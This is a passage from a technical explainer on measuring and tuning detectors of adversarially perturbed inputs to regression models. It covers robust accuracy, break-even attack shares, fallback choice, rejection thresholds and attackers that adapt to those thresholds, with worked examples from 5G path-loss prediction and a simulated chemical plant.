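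Yun and colleagues call this share the joint success rate. Among the inputs that the classifier labels correctly before the attack, it is the fraction that the classifier mislabels afterward and the detector fails to flag. Robust accuracy is 1 minus the joint success rate, so it is the fraction that the classifier still labels correctly, the detector flags, or both.

Robust accuracy depended heavily on the attacker's knowledge of the detector. With a false alarm rate of 5% and the same ε, it was 97.6% against an attack that ignored the detector, but between 21% and 23% against one that took it into account. Pairing the detector with a classifier trained to resist attacks raised the lower result to about 93%, though this includes attacks that the classifier withstood without the detector's help.

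Robust accuracy is meaningful only at a stated false alarm rate, because a detector that flags every input scores 100%. In another test with an adaptive attacker, Yun and colleagues raised robust accuracy from 34% to 81% by allowing a false alarm rate of 50% instead of 5%, but few operators could accept losing half of their clean data.

### Robust accuracy for a regressor

A regressor's predictions are rarely exactly right, so the measure allows them to deviate from the true value by up to t. It considers only records whose clean predictions are within this tolerance. An attack succeeds jointly if it pushes the prediction more than t from the true value and the detector doesn't flag the record. Robust accuracy is again 1 minus the share of joint successes.

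Suppose t is 5 decibels and an attack raises every prediction by 4. The errors below are predictions minus true values, in decibels.

| Record | Clean error | Error after attack | Flagged? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | 0 | No | Within tolerance |
| 2 | −1 | +3 | Yes | Within tolerance, flagged anyway |
| 3 | 0 | +4 | No | Within tolerance |
| 4 | +2 | +6 | Yes | Harmful but caught |
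| 5 | +3 | +7 | No | Joint success |
| 6 | +4 | +8 | Yes | Harmful but caught |
| 7 | +7 | +11 | No | Excluded, too far off before the attack |

Six records qualify. The attack pushes three of them beyond the tolerance, and the detector flags two of those. The joint success rate is 1/6, or 17%, and robust accuracy is 83%, up from 50% without the detector. The detector's ordinary recall is 3/7, or 43%, because recall also includes the attacks that did no harm. An adaptive attacker might succeed more often, so the same calculation should use the strongest attack found against the regressor and detector together.

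The result depends on the tolerance, t. If t is 3 decibels, only records 2 to 5 qualify, records 3 and 5 become joint successes, and robust accuracy falls to 50%. A study should therefore fix t in advance, based on how large an error the application can tolerate, and preferably report results for several values.

The study should also report how many records it excluded and the largest error among unflagged records. In this example, the largest error is on record 7, where the attack made an already poor prediction 4 decibels worse without affecting robust accuracy.

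## When does rejecting suspicious inputs improve the regressor's results?

Flagging a record helps only if the fallback is more accurate than the regressor would have been. A detector can therefore make a system's predictions worse despite excellent recall, or improve them without catching any attacks. The outcome depends on how common attacks are, how much damage they do and how accurate the fallback is.

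### The expected error with and without a detector

Let π be the attack share, r the attack recall and f the false alarm rate. Let C be the regressor's average error on clean records, A its average error on perturbed ones, and F the average error when the system uses the fallback. Without a detector, the expected error is (1 − π)·C + π·A. With one, it is

π·(r·F + (1 − r)·A) + (1 − π)·(f·F + (1 − f)·C)

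The difference is the gain from detection:

gain = π·r·(A − F) − (1 − π)·f·(F − C)

Each attack that the detector catches reduces the total error by A − F, and each false alarm increases it by F − C. A detector is therefore useful only when F lies between C and A. If F is larger than A, even a perfect detector makes the results worse. If F is smaller than C, the system should always use the fallback.

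The 2016 paper *Adversarial Examples Detection in Deep Networks with Convolutional Filter Statistics* similarly argues that declining to classify an image is worthwhile when the penalty for declining is lower than the expected error on adversarial inputs. Without better information, it assumes that this error equals the error rate of random guessing, which is 90% with ten classes. A regressor's error has no comparable default value, so developers have to measure A.

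Rejecting flagged inputs leaves the overall MSE unchanged when π/(1 − π) = f·(F − C)/(r·(A − F)), where π is the share of perturbed records, f is the detector's false alarm rate, r is its recall, and C, A and F are the MSEs on clean inputs, on perturbed inputs and of the fallback. In the 5G study, C was about 38.5 and A about 51.4, and the best detector had a recall of roughly 98% and a false alarm rate of roughly 2%. With a fallback whose MSE is 45, each caught attack reduces the squared error by an average of 6.4 and each false alarm increases it by 6.5, so the detector lowers the overall MSE only if more than about 2% of records are perturbed. If the attack raised the MSE to 200, that threshold would fall to about 0.09%, or one record in 1,200.

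| MSE of the fallback | Break-even attack share, A = 51.4 | Break-even attack share, A = 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.3% | 0.02% |
| 45 | 2.0% | 0.09% |
| 50 | 14% | 0.16% |
| 193 | never | 31% |

For the mild attack, raising the fallback's MSE from 45 to 50 multiplies the break-even share by seven, so improving the fallback can help more than improving the detector.

### Choosing a fallback

The system in the last row of the table replaces every flagged prediction with the average path loss. By the definition of R², this fallback has an MSE of C/(1 − R²), which is 38.5/0.2, or about 193. If every record were perturbed, rejection would raise the MSE from 51.4 to about 190, doing far more harm than the attack. Even with no attacks, false alarms would raise it from 38.5 to 41.6. In general, the average outcome is a worthwhile fallback only against an attack that pushes R² below zero.

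The last accepted record, which the solar forecasting system used, is often a better fallback. If the regressor's errors on clean records average zero regardless of how much the prediction has changed, this fallback has an MSE of about C + D, where D is the mean squared change in the clean prediction since that record. An F of 45 means that predictions have typically changed by 2.5 decibels. The fallback has a lower MSE than the regressor under the 5G attack only if D is below 12.9, a typical change of 3.6 decibels, which is the same amount that the attack shifts each prediction. If predictions drift randomly by about 1 decibel per reading, the old record is as bad as the attack after 13 readings, so this fallback can stop helping during a long attack.

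The old record also has to come from the same source as the rejected input. The 5G dataset is a snapshot of different users, and substituting a random other user's record would give an MSE of about 350, which is worse than predicting the average.

A new measurement can bring F close to C, plus any loss from the delay, but only if the attacker doesn't alter that measurement too. If the fallback chooses between several models, an attacker can also try to influence the choice. *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (2025) tested a system that predicts Californian house prices and can pass each record to one of three other models. Its RMSE was 0.17 on clean data and up to 0.41 when an attack targeted one of these models, an almost sixfold increase in squared error. The RMSE of the paper's more robust version stayed at 0.18.

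### When flagged records are not average

The gain formula assumes that flagged records have the average error for their class, but a detector may flag records with higher or lower errors. The result is exact only if C and A are the average errors that the regressor would have made on the flagged clean and flagged perturbed records.

If the detector tends to flag clean records that are hard to predict, false alarms add less error than the formula predicts. For example, if the regressor's MSE on the flagged clean records would have been 60 and the fallback's MSE is 45, each false alarm reduces the squared error by 15 on average, and the detector improves the results even when nobody attacks. However, records that are hard for the regressor are often hard for the fallback too, which raises F.

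Rejecting suspicious inputs can increase the error if the detector misses the most harmful attacks. Suppose the regressor's MSE over all attacks is 51.4 without rejection, and the detector catches 98% of them, on which the MSE would have been only 44. The MSE on the missed 2% must then be about 414. With a fallback MSE of 45, rejection slightly increases the average error, because the fallback is slightly worse than the regressor on the caught attacks and the large errors on the missed ones remain.

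Developers who have true values for their test records don't need the assumption. They can replace each flagged prediction with the fallback's and measure the error over all records.

### Why the error on retained records can mislead

Many studies measure the regressor's error only on the inputs that the detector accepts. That error can be lower than the clean baseline even though the regressor hasn't changed.

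Suppose a regressor has an MSE of 20 on 900 easy clean records and 205 on 100 hard ones, which gives an overall MSE of 38.5. If the detector wrongly flags 20 of the hard records, the MSE on the remaining 980 falls to 35.1. But if the fallback's MSE on those 20 is 250, the MSE over all 1,000 records rises to 39.4, so the users are worse off.

Either this kind of selection or chance could explain the small drop in MSE in the 5G study, from 38.51 before the attack to 37.55 on the retained records. For selection to explain it, the clean records that the detector wrongly flagged would need an MSE of about 99, roughly two and a half times the average. This assumes that about 2% of the retained records were missed attacks of average harm and that the detector wrongly flagged 2% of the clean records. Legashev and colleagues do not report the error on the wrongly flagged records, which would show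 whether selection or chance is the better explanation.

Any such figure should therefore appear with the coverage, here the share of clean records that the system still answers, or 1 − f. In the example with 1,000 records, a detector that flagged every hard record would cut the retained MSE to 20, but coverage would fall to 90%. Research on selective prediction, in which a model may decline to answer, usually defines coverage as the share of all inputs accepted, as *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* (2026) does. Under attack, that definition counts correct rejections of perturbed inputs together with false rejections of clean ones. The 5G detector probably passed only about 40% of all test records, but about 98% of the clean ones.

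Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, show how misleading a result computed only on retained inputs can be. They tested 12 methods that give each prediction a range meant to contain the true value 95% of the time. The hardest tests used conditions absent from the training data, such as older concrete or a new engine fault, rather than attacks. For the 11 methods that never reject an input, the ranges contained the true value only 40% to 75% of the time on average.

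The twelfth method can abstain when too little of its calibration data resembles the new input. Its ranges contained the true value for 88% of the points it answered, but it abstained on 85% of points, including every point in three of the seven datasets. On the concrete data, it answered few points, and its ranges contained the true value for only 67% of them. Lawal and colleagues always report the abstention rate beside such figures.

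### Difficult records and altered ones

The theory of when a regressor should reject an input mostly concerns difficult inputs. In *Regression with Cost-based Rejection*, Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2023) prove that, under squared error and a fixed rejection cost, the system should reject a record when the variance of the outcomes that such records can have exceeds the cost. This variance is the expected squared error of the best prediction, which is the average of those outcomes. *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) uses the same rule.

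The variance is usually unknown, so Cheng and colleagues train a regressor and a rejector together and treat rejection as binary classification. The training loss penalises accepting a record in proportion to the squared error and rejecting it in proportion to the rejection cost. Like a detector, the rejector is a binary classifier, but it learns which records are hard to predict, not which ones someone has altered. An attack can move a record to a region where outcomes vary little, and the variance rule would then accept a wrong prediction.

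*Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) distinguishes ambiguity rejection, which rejects inputs the model is likely to get wrong, from novelty rejection, which rejects inputs unlike the training data. A one-class detector performs novelty rejection.

Recent results on ordinary data also suggest that a regressor's own uncertainty only partly indicates when its output is wrong. In *Selective Prediction Intervals*, Rubi and Katz (2026) used 18 tabular datasets to study models that predict both a number and a range. The width of the range predicted large errors in the number fairly well, with an AUC of 0.72. But width had an AUC of only 0.38 for predicting which ranges missed the true value, so the ranges that missed tended to be narrow.

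Rubi and Katz trained two selectors, one to detect predicted ranges likely to miss the true value and one to detect point predictions likely to be badly placed within the range. Their system answers only if both selectors accept the input. With the same predictor, this method beat rejecting wide ranges on all 18 datasets, on a score that penalises both width and misses. They describe regression with a reject option as comparatively unexplored.

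If a system could identify which records an attacker had altered, it could abstain on exactly those. Its loss would then be the altered share times the penalty for abstaining, plus the loss on clean records. In *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, Kalai and Kanade (2021) prove that an algorithm can guarantee a loss of this form without identifying the altered records. The algorithm abstains where doing so most reduces the worst loss implied by any model consistent with the training data. This computation is efficient for linear regression.

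However, the guarantee doesn't carry over to falsified sensor readings, because it assumes that the correct output for an altered input is the one for the altered values. If an attacker changes a user's reported distance from 50 to 80 metres, the correct path loss under that assumption is the one at 80 metres, even though the user is still at 50. Kalai and Kanade also note that their algorithms are not robust to small perturbations, although they may abstain on some of the perturbed inputs.

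### Where to set the threshold

For a single record, let p be the probability that it is perturbed, and suppose again that errors are average for each class. The system should reject the record when p·A + (1 − p)·C exceeds F, which means when

p > (F − C)/(A − C)

With C = 38.5 and F = 45, the cut-off is 50% if A is 51.4 but only 4% if A is 200, so a more damaging attack justifies rejecting records on weaker evidence.

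If the developer trained the detector on equal numbers of clean and perturbed records, but only 1% of records in deployment are perturbed, these cut-offs correspond to well-calibrated scores of about 0.99 and 0.81. The default cut-off of 0.5 would be too low in both cases.

The same trade-off determines the best point on the ROC curve. Lowering the threshold reduces MSE as long as each additional percentage point of false alarms adds more than (1 − π)(F − C)/(π(A − F)) percentage points of recall. The table gives the gain in MSE for three thresholds of an invented detector, again with C = 38.5 and F = 45.

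| Attack share | A | Strict: r = 80%, f = 0.1% | Medium: r = 98%, f = 2% | Loose: r = 99.9%, f = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 51.4 | +0.04 | −0.07 | −0.58 |
| 1% | 200 | +1.23 | +1.39 | +0.91 |
| 20% | 200 | +24.80 | +30.28 | +30.45 |

Each threshold is best in one row. A developer who doesn't know what share of inputs are attacked can calculate each threshold's gain over a plausible range of shares and choose one that avoids large losses anywhere in that range.

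If people have to handle the alarms, their capacity also limits which threshold can be used. With 100,000 records a day and an attack share of 1%, the medium threshold produces about 2,960 alarms and the strict one about 900. Operators who can handle 1,000 a day would have to use the strict threshold, even if A is 200 and the medium one would give a lower error. An attacker could also send crude perturbations to use up the operators' time.

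Some methods instead fix the share of inputs to reject. *Regression with reject option and application to kNN* (2020) does this for ordinary regression, and *Distributional regression with reject option* (Dombry and Zaoui, 2025) does it for models that predict a distribution of outcomes. *Bounded-Abstention Multi-horizon Time-series Forecasting* (2026) requires a forecaster to make predictions for a minimum share of inputs, but lets it abstain on individual time steps rather than the whole forecast.

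Rejecting a fixed share of inputs keeps the workload predictable but works poorly against attacks. A system that always rejects 3% of its inputs discards 3% of clean records when there is no attack. When 20% of records are perturbed, it catches at most 15% of them. Fixing the false alarm rate on clean records instead lets the number of rejections rise during an attack.

### When the attacker responds to the threshold

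All these calculations treat recall and the damage per attack as fixed, but an attacker who knows the threshold can choose a perturbation that stays just below it. *Adversarial Regression for Detecting Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Ghafouri, Vorobeychik and Koutsoukos, 2018) models this as a Stackelberg game. The defender first commits to a set of thresholds, and the attacker, who knows the whole system, responds with the most damaging attack that triggers no alarm.

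Their detectors use thresholds on prediction error rather than trained classifiers. For each important sensor, a regression model predicts the reading from other measurements, and the system raises an alarm if the actual reading differs from the prediction by more than that sensor's threshold. The attacker can alter a limited number of sensors and tries to change one important reading as much as possible. The defender wants to minimise the largest change the attacker can make without raising the total number of false alarms much above a baseline.

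Finding the best attack is computationally hard in general, so Ghafouri and colleagues use a heuristic for the thresholds:

1. Set the thresholds to give the desired number of false alarms.
2. Compute the strongest undetected attack on each important sensor.
3. Lower the threshold of the sensor where the attack has the most impact, which increases false alarms there.
4. Raise the threshold of the sensor where it has the least impact, to bring the total back down.
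5. Repeat until the worst impact stops falling.

For example, suppose two sensors have normally distributed prediction errors with a standard deviation of 1, and both thresholds are 3. An attacker who controls only one sensor can shift its reading by 3 on average without an alarm. If each unit of shift does 3 units of harm at the first sensor and 1 at the second, the worst harm is 9. Changing the thresholds to 2.8 and 3.6 leaves the total false alarm rate at about 0.54% but cuts the worst harm to 8.4.

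They tested the method on a simulation of the Tennessee-Eastman process, a standard model of a chemical plant. The plant has five critical sensors, which measure the reactor's pressure, temperature and level, and the levels in two other units. In one attack, with no detector running, the reactor's pressure passed its safety limit of 3,000 kilopascals after two hours. The baseline thresholds allowed one expected false alarm per hour, or one per 100 time steps.

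Attacks that evaded the baseline detectors were still very effective. Neural networks predicted the readings more accurately than linear regression, but they often let the attacker push the readings further. With the linear detectors, the new thresholds substantially reduced the worst impact without increasing the total number of false alarms. The paper presents these results only in graphs and tests the new thresholds only with linear regression.

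The method also moves false alarms from one sensor to another, which can change who deals with them without the total showing it. Because the method compares impacts across sensors, its result depends on how the defender weighs a change in pressure against a change in level.

The best thresholds may also vary over time. An abstract on the website of CPS-VO, an online community for research on cyber-physical systems, describes a related game in which the defender can adjust the threshold as conditions change. In a case study of contamination attacks on water networks, adjustable thresholds clearly outperformed fixed ones.

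A detector can therefore be worth having even if it never catches an attack. Suppose an attacker could raise the MSE on perturbed records to 200, but has to keep it to 51.4 to avoid detection. Recall is then zero, but at an attack share of 1%, the smaller perturbations lower the system's MSE by about 1.49. False alarms, at a rate of 2% and with a fallback MSE of 45, add 0.13, so the net reduction is about 1.36.
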